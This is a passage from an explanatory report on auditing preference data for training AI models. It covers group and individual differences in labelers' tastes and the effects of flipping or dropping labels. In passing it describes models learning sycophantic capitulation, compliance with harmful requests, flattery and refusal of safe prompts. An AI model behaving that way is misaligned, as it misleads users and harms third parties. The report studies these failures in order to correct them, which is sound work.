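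The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of their ranges, another version of the method ranked the harmful response higher for only 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, while its agreement on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. They tested only the reward models' scores, not assistants trained on them. Ranking by the low end also favors whichever labelers object most strongly. That is sensible when they object to dangerous advice, but on a mixture of Reddit and HH-RLHF it could also teach an assistant to avoid jokes.

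## Comparing demographic and cultural groups

Averaging over all of a dataset's labelers can hide differences between groups. If Indians and Americans want different things from an assistant, a reward model trained on everyone's labels will favor whichever group supplied more of them.

Researchers have looked for differences between groups in two ways. One is to extract a constitution from each group's choices and test it on the other groups' choices. The other is to fit one model to everyone's choices and test whether a trait's effect depends on the labeler's group. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets suit both approaches because they record labelers' demographics. Community Alignment has more data per labeler, with a median of 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

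### A constitution for each group

Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models separately for people from different regions, using the opening turns of 6,669 conversations by 1,246 participants. Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked 14th overall but 7th among participants from Africa. Llama 2 7B ranked 7th overall but 14th among participants from Asia. A ranking doesn't show why a group likes a model, so Findeis and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to look for reasons.

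The researchers chose two groups, from regions they did not name, whose opinion of one model differed from the average. For Group A, they took 30 pairs in which members preferred Mistral 7B to another model. For Group B, they took 80 pairs in which members preferred another model to Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o wrote a constitution for each group and then labeled both sets of pairs with each constitution. The researchers repeated this with six random seeds.

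On both sets, the group's own constitution recovered the most labels, more than GPT-4o without a constitution. The other group's constitution transferred poorly. Group A's constitutions favored concise responses, while Group B's were more varied but often favored more detailed descriptions.

These results are weak evidence that the groups' tastes differ. There were too few pairs to hold any out, so the researchers tested each constitution on the same pairs used to generate it, which gives a group's own constitution an advantage. The samples are also small, so the standard error of an agreement rate can be as high as 9 percentage points with 30 pairs and nearly 6 with 80.

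A more serious problem is that the researchers left out the pairs in which Group A's members rejected Mistral 7B, so Mistral 7B won every pair in the group's set. If it writes shorter answers than its rivals, the method will find a preference for concise answers in any group, even one that usually dislikes them. Similarly, Group B's constitutions may describe only what Llama 2 7B's answers lacked.

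As a control, researchers could extract a constitution from pairs in which everyone else preferred Mistral 7B. If it also favored conciseness, the principle would describe the model rather than Group A. Better still, they could use all of a group's pairs, including those Mistral 7B lost, and test the constitution on held-out pairs.

The regional rankings may also be partly noise. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people were noisy enough to make the top ten models look about evenly matched. They recruited at least 300 people each for the UK and US samples. That leaves at most 900 of the 1,500 participants for all other regions combined, or fewer than 200 per region on average.

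### Group-specific effects in one model

Movva and colleagues grouped Community Alignment's annotators in five ways. For each grouping, they tested whether the effect of any of the 31 named features differed between groups. The table lists the features whose effects differed significantly.

| Grouping | Features whose effect differs between groups | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections; sustainability; community ties; technology; food | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
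| Country | Drafting text without an outline or letter template; traditional, cautious choices; gradual preparation before acting; sustainability; technology | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Education | Prose instead of lists; concrete suggestions without social critique; cultural or spiritual reflections; technology | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Age | Prose instead of lists | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gender | Prose instead of lists; well-being and relaxation | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

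The table contains 17 significant results from 155 tests. Movva and colleagues corrected for testing 31 features but not for testing five groupings. Correcting for all 155 tests would leave 11 significant results and remove every difference on technology. Three of the five features that differ by country would remain significant: letter templates, traditional choices and gradual preparation.

The country results cover only the third of Community Alignment's comparisons that are in English, because Movva and colleagues left out the rest. A Brazilian who talks to an assistant in English may have different tastes from one who uses Portuguese, so the analysis could miss or distort differences between countries. Annotators also wrote most of their own prompts, so some of the differences may come from what they asked about.

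The published results are p-values, without the size or direction of any difference. With enough data, a tiny difference can have a tiny p-value, but a rough size is easy to calculate. Suppose that the analysis used about 80,000 pairs, roughly the English share of the dataset, and that each grouping splits them into two equal halves. The standard error of the difference between two groups' coefficients is then about

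4 / √80,000 = 0.014.

The gap between the groups' coefficients is about 0.10 (about 7.4 standard errors) for politics and spiritual reflections, and about 0.065 (about 4.6 standard errors) for gender and prose. With a gap of 0.10, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature that leaves one group's win probability at 50% moves the other group's to about 52.5%. The true number of pairs could differ, and a smaller number would imply larger gaps, but none of these differences looks large next to the differences between individuals.

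### How much individuals differ

To measure individual differences, Movva and colleagues gave every annotator in Community Alignment a separate coefficient for each feature:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_a·z + γ·x), where β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

β_a is annotator a's coefficient for the feature z, β is the average of these coefficients, and τ is their standard deviation. As before, x is the difference in length. This is called a random-slopes model because each annotator's slope, β_a, is drawn at random from a common distribution. If τ is zero, all annotators give the feature the same weight.

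The researchers fitted a regression for each annotator, then combined the results to estimate β and τ. The standard deviation of the individual estimates would overstate τ because each estimate includes sampling error. With 100 pairs, a person's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.2, so even people with identical tastes would appear to differ by about that much. The combining step estimates this error and removes it from τ.

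The table shows the five features with the largest spread and two of those with the smallest. The last column is the share of annotators whose taste is the opposite of the average. The researchers report this share for the first feature, and for the others it follows from the mean and standard deviation.

| Feature | Average coefficient (β) | Standard deviation (τ) | Share with the opposite taste |
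|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts text without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions without social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasizes sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No economic or financial framing | 0.07 | 0.08 | 19% |
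| Emphasizes outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators disagree far more about prose versus lists than about anything else. On average, they strongly prefer lists, but nearly one in five prefers prose. Formatting is therefore a natural feature to personalize, and Movva and colleagues tried adjusting only this feature for each annotator.

The share of annotators whose taste is opposite to the average can mislead if it is reported without the standard deviation. About as many annotators go against the average on economic framing as on prose, but almost none feel strongly about economic framing. An annotator two standard deviations above the average on economic framing has a coefficient of only 0.23. The equivalent coefficient for prose is 0.47, which is stronger than the average annotator's dislike of prose.

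The 18% figure also depends on the assumption that tastes follow a normal distribution. If annotators fell into two groups, one that wants lists and one that wants prose, the true share could be quite different. The ranking of features by spread is more robust. Two random halves of the annotators with at least 200 annotations gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.77.

### What the spread means for group averages

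If the gender gap on prose is about 0.065, the standard deviation between individuals is more than six times as large. With the average of −0.37 and the same spread in both groups, about 21% of one gender would prefer prose, compared with 17% of the other. Gender would account for less than 1% of the variation between people. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the group that likes prose more would have the stronger preference for it only about 54% of the time. A developer would therefore gain almost nothing by formatting responses according to the user's gender.

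The spread also shows how far the p-values overstate the certainty of group differences, since Movva and colleagues' group regressions treat every label as independent. For an average over n annotators with m pairs each, the variance is about

(τ² + 4/m) / n

The regressions leave out τ². With 100 pairs per annotator, 4/m is 0.04. For prose, τ² is 0.18, so the true standard error is about 2.3 times as large as the regression assumes. The association between gender and prose would fall from 4.6 standard errors to about 2, which would not be significant after correcting for testing 31 features. For politics and spiritual reflections, τ is only half as large, so the association would fall from 7.4 standard errors to about 5 and remain highly significant.

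This rough calculation suggests that the evidence for the gender, age and education differences on prose is much weaker than it looks. Prose appears in three of the five rows of the table of group differences, and individuals vary more on it than on any other feature. A random split of annotators into two groups would often produce a "significant" difference on such a feature. Movva and colleagues could test this by shuffling the demographic labels among annotators and repeating the analysis.

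### Five countries and 21 models

The largest study of country differences is a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before collecting the Community Alignment dataset. Through the pollster YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in their own language and chose between four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the responses, one for each end of a scale of values and a balanced one in between. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

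Most of the prompts concerned two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Each choice scores 0 for one end of the scale, 0.5 for the balanced response or 1 for the other end, and a person's score on the scale is the average over their choices.

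Scores in all five countries clustered around the balanced point, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. A country's average therefore describes few of its people well. The same is true of the prose and gender averages in Community Alignment.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and an AI judge scored the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. This bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

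Noise explains some of why people's scores are more spread out than the models'. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two scales, each person's score on a scale was an average of about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would typically score about 0.15 from the middle, so even a population with no real differences would look varied. The models' scores averaged about three times as many prompts, so they contain less noise. But noise can't explain why the models' scores are in one corner while people's are centered on the balanced point.

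*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with other values. The researchers gave people and models ten scenarios that each set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user who has had a bad day wants help writing a resignation letter. The assistant can either write the letter as requested or first go through the user's savings and job prospects. Safety was the top value for 33% of the 1,649 American participants, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. Neither autonomy nor helpfulness was the top value for any of the 23 models. After accounting for measurement noise, the researchers estimate that the models' range on each dimension was about 39% as wide as people's.

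Most preference datasets use models' default responses, so small differences between groups in these datasets are weak evidence that the groups want the same thing. Community Alignment's responses are more varied, which makes it better suited to finding group differences. The strongest difference in it concerns politics and spiritual reflections.

### How well demographics predict preferences

Mitic and colleagues recruited at least 100 people for each of five positions on a political scale, so their data should show a strong link between politics and values if one exists. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, and found a value of 0.05. A table of five political positions by five values with 1,649 people would give a V of about 0.05 by chance even if politics and top values were unrelated. If the researchers computed V from such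 a table, they found no detectable link.

However, their measure of each person's values is noisy, which would weaken any link. Each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios, so a single choice can change someone's top value. The researchers asked every question twice with the options reversed and counted only consistent answers, but people answered consistently 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. The sample is also entirely American, so the result can't show whether countries differ.

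Annotators' demographics also did little to predict how often AI labels matched their own. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four existing datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They collected about 75,000 labels using three differently worded prompts. They then ran regressions to predict whether a model's label would match each human annotator's, based on the annotator's gender, race and education, the prompt, and how much the annotators disagreed about the text.

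How much annotators disagreed about a text was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with them. The chance of a model agreeing with a given demographic group ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55, and the groups that models agreed with more changed from dataset to dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with language models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

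The first finding is partly arithmetic, because when annotators split evenly on whether a comment is toxic, any label a model gives will match only half of them. The second finding is more informative, but it is about how often the models agree with each group, not how often the groups agree with each other. If men and women disagreed about many comments, and a model matched men on half of these and women on the other half, its overall agreement with both groups would be the same, and the regression would find no gender effect.

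Grouping people as white or non-white, as Brown and colleagues did, could also hide differences, since the second group combines people with very different backgrounds. In addition, annotators judged single texts rather than choosing between two responses. The study is decent evidence that broad demographic categories poorly predict an individual's labels, but weaker evidence that groups agree about what an assistant should do.

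### When small averages still matter

A modest gap between group averages can mean a large gap at the extremes. If two political groups' average preferences for spiritual reflections differ by roughly 0.10, and the standard deviation between annotators is 0.21, about 16% of one group would prefer spiritual reflections to practical details, compared with about 7% of the other. A developer who removed spiritual content because the average annotator dislikes it would affect the first group much more.

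Small gaps also matter when one group decides for everyone. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with PRISM's representative samples from the UK and the US. They drew a random panel, let it choose the model with the highest average rating, and measured how well that model suited other participants by its average rating and how often people chose it.

In the US sample, larger panels generally chose better models. All-male panels tended to choose models that served the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 white participants chose models that were better on average across the population but worse for non-white participants.

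The same simulation shows the limits of choosing one model for everybody. Participants in the US sample chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it next to three others, compared with 25% expected by chance. Whoever is on the panel, most people would have preferred a different model. Better demographic representation reduces the harm to particular groups, but much of the disagreement is between individuals within each group.

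A small average gap between groups can also come from sharp disagreement on a few topics, such as abortion or religion. Comparing the groups on Community Alignment's shared prompts could reveal this.

### Small cells, stated values and stereotypes

Community Alignment has too few annotators to study narrow groups such as older conservative women in Italy. Dividing its 3,603 annotators by five countries, two genders, four age bands and three political positions gives 120 cells of about 30 people each. With 100 pairs per person, the difference between two such cells on prose would have a standard error of about 0.12, nearly twice the estimated gender gap of 0.065. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take roughly 800 annotators per group. Detecting the larger gap on politics and spiritual reflections would take about 130.

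Collecting more pairs from the same people improves precision only up to a point. If each annotator labeled 1,000 pairs instead of 100, the standard error for prose would fall by only about 9%, because most of it comes from differences between people. Someone planning to compare groups should therefore recruit more people before asking each one for more labels. Personalization, however, requires many labels from each person.

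Asking people directly what they value would be cheaper, but the answers may not match their choices. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. After each conversation, they rated their preferred model on the same qualities and rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two later ratings correlated strongly with each other for every quality except safety, but only weakly with the earlier survey answers.

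Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the mismatch. It may also arise partly because most participants rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. Such similar ratings can't predict much about how participants differ. People disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

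Group constitutions also risk turning weak statistical patterns into claims about people. "Select the more concise response" sounds like a fact about everyone born in a region, even if the principle was extracted from 30 pairs chosen because one model won them. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations can fit the same data and that someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution.

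Reporting the spread within each group next to its average would make group differences harder to read as stereotypes. "21% of one group and 17% of the other prefer prose" is much harder to read that way than "the first group prefers prose more", although both sentences describe the same data.

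## Relabeling, dropping or reweighting data after an audit

An audit can show that labelers reward something the developer doesn't want an assistant to learn, such as complying with dangerous requests. It can also show that people disagree about a trait, such as using prose instead of lists. The developer can then flip labels, drop pairs, drop annotators, control for the trait statistically, or let its weight vary by user. The developer can also leave the data alone, but the assistant will then learn whatever the labels reward.

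### What each option does to the labels

Arena's refusals show how flipping and dropping differ. In about 16% of pairs, one response refuses more than the other, and the refusing response wins about 34.5% of the time. In 10,000 pairs, there would be 1,600 such pairs, with 552 wins and 1,048 losses for the refusal, so the strength is

(552 − 1,048) / 10,000 = −0.05.

Dropping 496 of the losses would bring the strength to zero. Flipping 248 would too, because each flip removes a loss and adds a win.

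Dropping pairs can change what a model learns even when every label stays the same. A developer who deletes the 1,048 pairs in which the refusal lost and keeps the 552 in which it won teaches the model to favor refusals. Deleting all 1,600 pairs leaves no evidence about refusals, but it also discards what those pairs showed about clarity, accuracy and any other differences between the responses.

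Flipping a label makes sense when the developer can state a rule by which it is wrong. Dropping the example is better when the label looks unreliable but the right one isn't clear. Dropping annotators is for people who label carelessly or at random, regardless of the trait.

Statistical control keeps every vote. For a ranking, the developer adds the trait to the Bradley-Terry model:

Pr(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β·z)

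Here s_A and s_B are the two AI models' scores, and z is 1 if only A's response shows the trait, −1 if only B's does, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures how much voters favor the trait, so the scores compare the models as if their responses had matched on it. Arena controls for style this way in its own rankings. The method removes the reward for a trait but doesn't penalize it, which is appropriate for headings but probably too weak for instructions on hurting someone. If better answers tend to show the trait, β will also include some of the effect of quality.

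### Flipping 1,000 votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues tried flipping preference labels on Arena, using the refusal feature that their sparse autoencoder had found. In the pairs with the largest feature values, one response correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often complies, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs, then trained a small reward model (Llama-3.2-3B) on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

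Without any flips, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the benchmark's safety items, where guessing would score 25%. With 1,000 flips, it was right on 46.2%. Its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The original model had learned to prefer unsafe responses, since it scored 8.9% and a model indifferent to safety would score about 25%. The 37-point gain is large for 1,000 labels. About 16 of those points come from undoing the preference for unsafe responses, and the other 21 from learning to prefer safe ones.

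The result is also narrow. The reward model is small, the evidence comes from one benchmark, and the edited model still gets more than half of the safety items wrong. Nobody trained an assistant on its scores. A single accuracy figure can't show how often the model now favors refusing harmless requests, which is the most likely side effect of training it to reward refusals. The comparison was only with unedited data, so it doesn't show whether dropping the same 1,000 pairs would have worked as well.

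If a developer swaps the labels on every pair with a high feature value, the few pairs where voters chose the refusal will reward compliance. Setting the label to the refusal in all of them would be safer, because it changes only the pairs where voters chose compliance.

### Recomputing Arena's ratings

Movva and colleagues also recomputed Arena's ratings after flipping 1,000 votes, since a developer who wouldn't train on a preference for unsafe answers has little reason to rank models by it. Arena reports ratings on the Elo scale, which multiplies Bradley-Terry scores by about 174. A model with a 50-point lead over another wins 57% of the time.

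The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by 50 points or more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high ratings tended to lose the most, which suggests they refuse less often.

These shifts look too large for 1,000 flipped votes. If the ratings used 50,000 votes and the flips were spread evenly over the models, each model would have 2% of its votes reversed, which would change its win rate by at most two points and its rating by about 14. For 1,000 flips to produce a typical shift of 50 points, the dataset could contain only about 14,000 votes. The two Arena releases that Movva and colleagues used have "100K" and "140K" in their names, though filtering and ties would have considerably reduced the number of usable votes. The direction of the change is plausible, since models that refuse more should gain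 when refusals win, but the sizes need checking before anyone relies on an adjusted ranking.

### Flipping compared with dropping

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) makes the comparison missing from the Arena experiment, but with AI labels. It studies OLMo 2, an open language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly to make chosen responses more probable than rejected ones. The data contain 378,341 pairs of responses, generated by 20 language models and scored by GPT-4o.

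After this training, OLMo 2 still refused harmful requests but complied about 7% of the time when the request included a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before the training, it almost never complied.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activations for a harmful and a harmless answer to the same request and averaged the difference over 150 requests. They then looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. The top-ranked pairs were consistently harmful requests where GPT-4o had scored the complying response higher. The researchers dropped or flipped the top pairs, retraining the model each time, and did the same with random pairs. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, which was 7.6% with the original data.

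| Pairs changed | Ranked pairs, dropped | Ranked pairs, flipped | Random pairs, dropped | Random pairs, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| 12,000 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 30,000 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Dropping pairs worked better than flipping their labels at 3,000 and 12,000 pairs, even though flipping counts twice as much as dropping in the strength formula. Flipping worked better only at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labeled pairs to overcome the noise.

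Flipping the labels on 30,000 random pairs cut harmful responses from 7.6% to 5.0%, nearly half the improvement from flipping the ranked pairs. It also lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5% to 68.5%, and raised refusals of safe prompts from 6.8% to 10.8%. Before preference training, the model had solved 53.8% of the mathematics problems and refused 14.4% of the safe prompts, so random flipping seems to have partly undone both the good and bad effects of the training.

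Flipping the ranked pairs had almost the same side effects (a score of 68.2% on mathematics and refusals of 11.2% of safe prompts), so these effects probably come from reversing 8% of the labels, whichever labels are chosen. Dropping 30,000 ranked pairs left the mathematics score unchanged, and the rise in refusals of safe prompts was within the margin of error.

The three models trained after random deletions differ by up to 1.5 points, apparently by chance, so a one-point gap between two conditions is weak evidence of a real difference. This holds even where the published margins of error are smaller than one point, because they account only for the choice of test prompts.

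Xiao and Aranguri got their best result by dropping whole sources. They ranked the 20 language models by how often their chosen responses appeared among the most harmful-looking pairs, then removed every pair from the top four. Harmful responses fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method, with no clear loss in mathematics. Removing four of 20 sources may delete far more than 30,000 pairs, so the comparison with the other methods isn't fair, but the approach is simple to use when a dataset records which model wrote each response.

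Some developers drop pairs without naming a trait. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a recipe that removes pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response below the rejected one. In the paper's tests, mixtures that used only the other filtering steps generally beat one that used only this step. This step is also a risky way to correct labelers' mistakes, because the pairs it removes will include choices made by people with uncommon tastes as well as errors.

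### A trait that no single pair shows

Editing flagged pairs can't help when there are no pairs to flag. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" Preference training raised the rate at which the model gave up its correct answers from 12% to 32%.

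Nearly half of the preference pairs had no labeler. In these pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in when a user objects, and training on the pairs does make a model more likely to give in. A model trained on them alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a model trained on the same pairs with every label reversed.

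Yet the preference data does not look sycophantic. Blank and colleagues had a language model score how far each response endorsed the user's view. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, so a trait annotator looking for sycophancy would have reported a strength of about zero. The researchers also removed up to 60,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's ranking method, and the sycophancy remained. They estimate that a random 75,000 pairs are enough to produce the full effect, so deleting over 70% of the dataset at random would not reduce that effect.

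This probably happens because training moves the model toward the chosen writer and away from the rejected one in every respect, including how each would behave in conversations that the data don't contain. If so, the remedy is to change who writes the responses. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar rates of sycophancy, for example by having an AI judge pick from a large pool of models. The part of OLMo 3's data made that way had less than half the effect.

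Developers who audit only the labels would miss this. Separately testing the models that wrote the responses would have revealed the difference between them before training.

### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no preference, because people will answer even when they have no opinion. They looked for such answers in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

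The first measure compares scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items, and counts a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. A check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs found about 55% inconsistent, so the true rate is unclear. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. This looks like noise, but PRISM participants saw up to four responses side by side, and a plain greeting may score lower next to a warmer one.

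To study what happens when such people are left out, Ghafouri and colleagues used a second measure, based on 36 themes of harm such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected for a random set of the same person's ratings).

Three language models assigned the themes. The researchers kept only assignments on which all three agreed, and only themes in which the person had rated at least five prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts.

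The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering annotators changes the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five people, as a developer with a limited budget might use. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew the panel only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew it only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, filtering out inconsistent people changes about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes would also happen by chance, since small panels often disagree on borderline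 prompts. A comparison with panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would show how many.

The second measure can also mistake careful judgment for inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about drugs, three asking about health risks and two asking for recipes. Someone who rates all five around 80 gets a low ratio, while someone who reads more closely and rates the risk questions at 10 and the recipes at 90 gets a high one. Filtering would keep people who judge by topic and remove some who judge by the details of the request. People who find a whole topic harmful will tend to give higher ratings, which may partly explain why the consistent half looks stricter.

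Filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove the more permissive ones, and a developer could easily mistake the resulting shift toward stricter labels for an improvement in data quality. The people removed wouldn't come mainly from one demographic group, since gender, race, age, income and politics predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

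Showing annotators the same item twice is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, the rate at which an annotator repeats their earlier answers has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank the others.

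### Letting formatting vary by user

Some traits need no correction because neither side of the disagreement is wrong. Community Alignment's annotators, for example, disagreed most about the choice between prose and lists. Movva and colleagues tested whether a model could learn this preference for each person while treating everyone alike on other traits.

They first fitted a shared model on annotators who had labeled relatively little. For each of the others, they then estimated a personal adjustment to the coefficient for prose, using between one and 16 of that person's conversations. The estimate starts from the average person and moves toward the individual as evidence accumulates. Roughly, the weight on the person's own choices is

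τ² / (τ² + v),

where τ² is the variance between people (0.42² = 0.18 for prose) and v is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate. With 16 typical comparisons, v is about 0.25 and the weight about 0.4. Someone whose choices suggest a coefficient of 0.5, when the average is −0.37, would get one of about zero. The model would stop assuming that this person wants lists, but it wouldn't yet assume the opposite.

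Each person's data improved predictions for the held-out conversations, by up to 1.1% in AUC with 16 conversations. The gain is small, but it comes from one trait and very little data. The prose feature is active in only 16% of pairs, so 16 random pairs would include fewer than three that are informative about it. Choosing the pairs with the largest feature values gave better results when there were few conversations.

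Movva and colleagues accept that personalizing everything at once might predict choices better, but warn that it could trap people in echo chambers. The argument for starting with formatting is that users can easily notice and correct mistakes. A user who gets paragraphs but wanted a list can ask for one. If a model infers from 16 choices that a user likes one side of a political argument, the user may never notice what it now leaves out. Personalizing refusals would give the people who most want dangerous help a model that provides it.

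### Whose choice is it?

Movva and colleagues call many of the Arena votes "misaligned", but one can object that the voters chose the answers they wanted. A developer who flips those votes replaces people's choices with the developer's, so the resulting ranking no longer records people's preferences, even if it still appears to. The voters may also sometimes be right, since a model that refuses a harmless question should lose.

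One reply is that a vote shows what one person wanted from one conversation, while the people the response could hurt have no vote. Someone who asks for help harassing a former partner will prefer the model that helps, but the former partner would vote differently. Developers also shape the labels before anyone votes, through their instructions and choice of models. For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic told crowdworkers to choose the more harmful response, so developers have to reverse those choices to train a harmless assistant. However, those crowdworkers were following instructions, while Arena's visitors were voting for the answer they preferred.

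This reply is convincing when the harm falls on someone else, but much weaker for style. If a developer finds jokes undignified and flips votes that favored them, the change protects nobody, and the people whose votes were flipped have to read the resulting answers. Flattery is a harder case because the user enjoys it but may still be worse off.

Developers can avoid editing votes by collecting separate safety labels under explicit instructions, as Anthropic did, although the two sets of labels will conflict on some prompts. If they do edit votes, they can keep the originals, publish the changes and show both the original and adjusted rankings. The adjusted Arena ranking combines people's preferences with a safety rule, and its name should make this clear.

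### A procedure for editing preference data

1. Read a sample of the flagged pairs before changing any, with weak as well as strong feature values. Count how many labels are wrong by a written rule, and separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones. If a large share of the labels turn out to be defensible, narrow the rule or leave the data alone.
2. Fix the decision rule in advance, including the trait, the threshold, the number of pairs and the result that would make you abandon the edit. Trying 100, 300 and 1,000 flips and reporting the best will exaggerate the benefit. For a ranking, settle the rule before anyone sees which models gain, since a company has an interest in adjustments that favor its own model.
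3. Train on several versions of the data: unedited, with the flagged pairs dropped, with them flipped, and with the same number of random pairs dropped or flipped. Train each version more than once, because chance alone can move the results by a point or more.
4. Test for side effects on new prompts. After an edit that favors refusals, measure how often the model refuses safe requests, along with its mathematics and instruction following. Test the assistant as well as the reward model, if possible.
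5. Repeat the audit on the edited data. Refusals are usually short, so flipping 1,000 votes in their favor also rewards brevity, and a change in the strength of verbosity would reveal it.

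## What audits have changed in how feedback is collected and filtered

A company can ignore an audit or change its rules for unrelated reasons. Crediting a change to an audit therefore requires a dated finding about what the labels reward or how a ranking treats them, a documented change after that date, and a statement from the responsible body connecting the two. Incidents, such as public anger at a model's behavior, can also lead to change, but they aren't audits.

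The effect of an audit also depends on what it changed. A new ranking formula changes which models rank well but not the votes, so training on those votes has the same effect as before. A change to a dataset affects everyone who later trains on it, while a change to training directly affects an assistant's behavior.

| Case | What it affects | Dated finding | Documented change | Stated link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
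| Arena's style control, 2024 | Ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arena's sentiment control, 2025 | Ranking | Yes | Only a promise | Yes |
| Arena's search ranking without style control, 2025 | Ranking | Yes, without figures | Yes | Yes |
| Arena's "preliminary" scores, 2025 | Ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arena's filter for anomalous voters, 2025 | Votes behind the ranking | None published | Yes | No |
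| Arena's rule that tested and released models must match, 2026 | Ranking | An incident | Yes | Only to a general update |
| Arena's corrections for position and company, 2026 | Ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Community Alignment's varied responses | New dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Routing pairs to people or to an AI judge | Simulation only | Yes | No | No |
| Flipping Arena votes against refusals | Experiment only | Yes | No | No |
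| OpenAI's response to the flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Launch checks and training | An incident | Yes | Yes |

Five cases meet all three conditions. Four are changes to Arena's rankings and one is a new dataset. None changed how a leading developer trains its assistant.

### Style control

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced style control in its August 2024 post *Does style matter?* The group wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested.

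For every vote, they counted four things in each response: tokens, Markdown headers, bold passages and list items. They then took the relative difference between the two responses and rescaled it:

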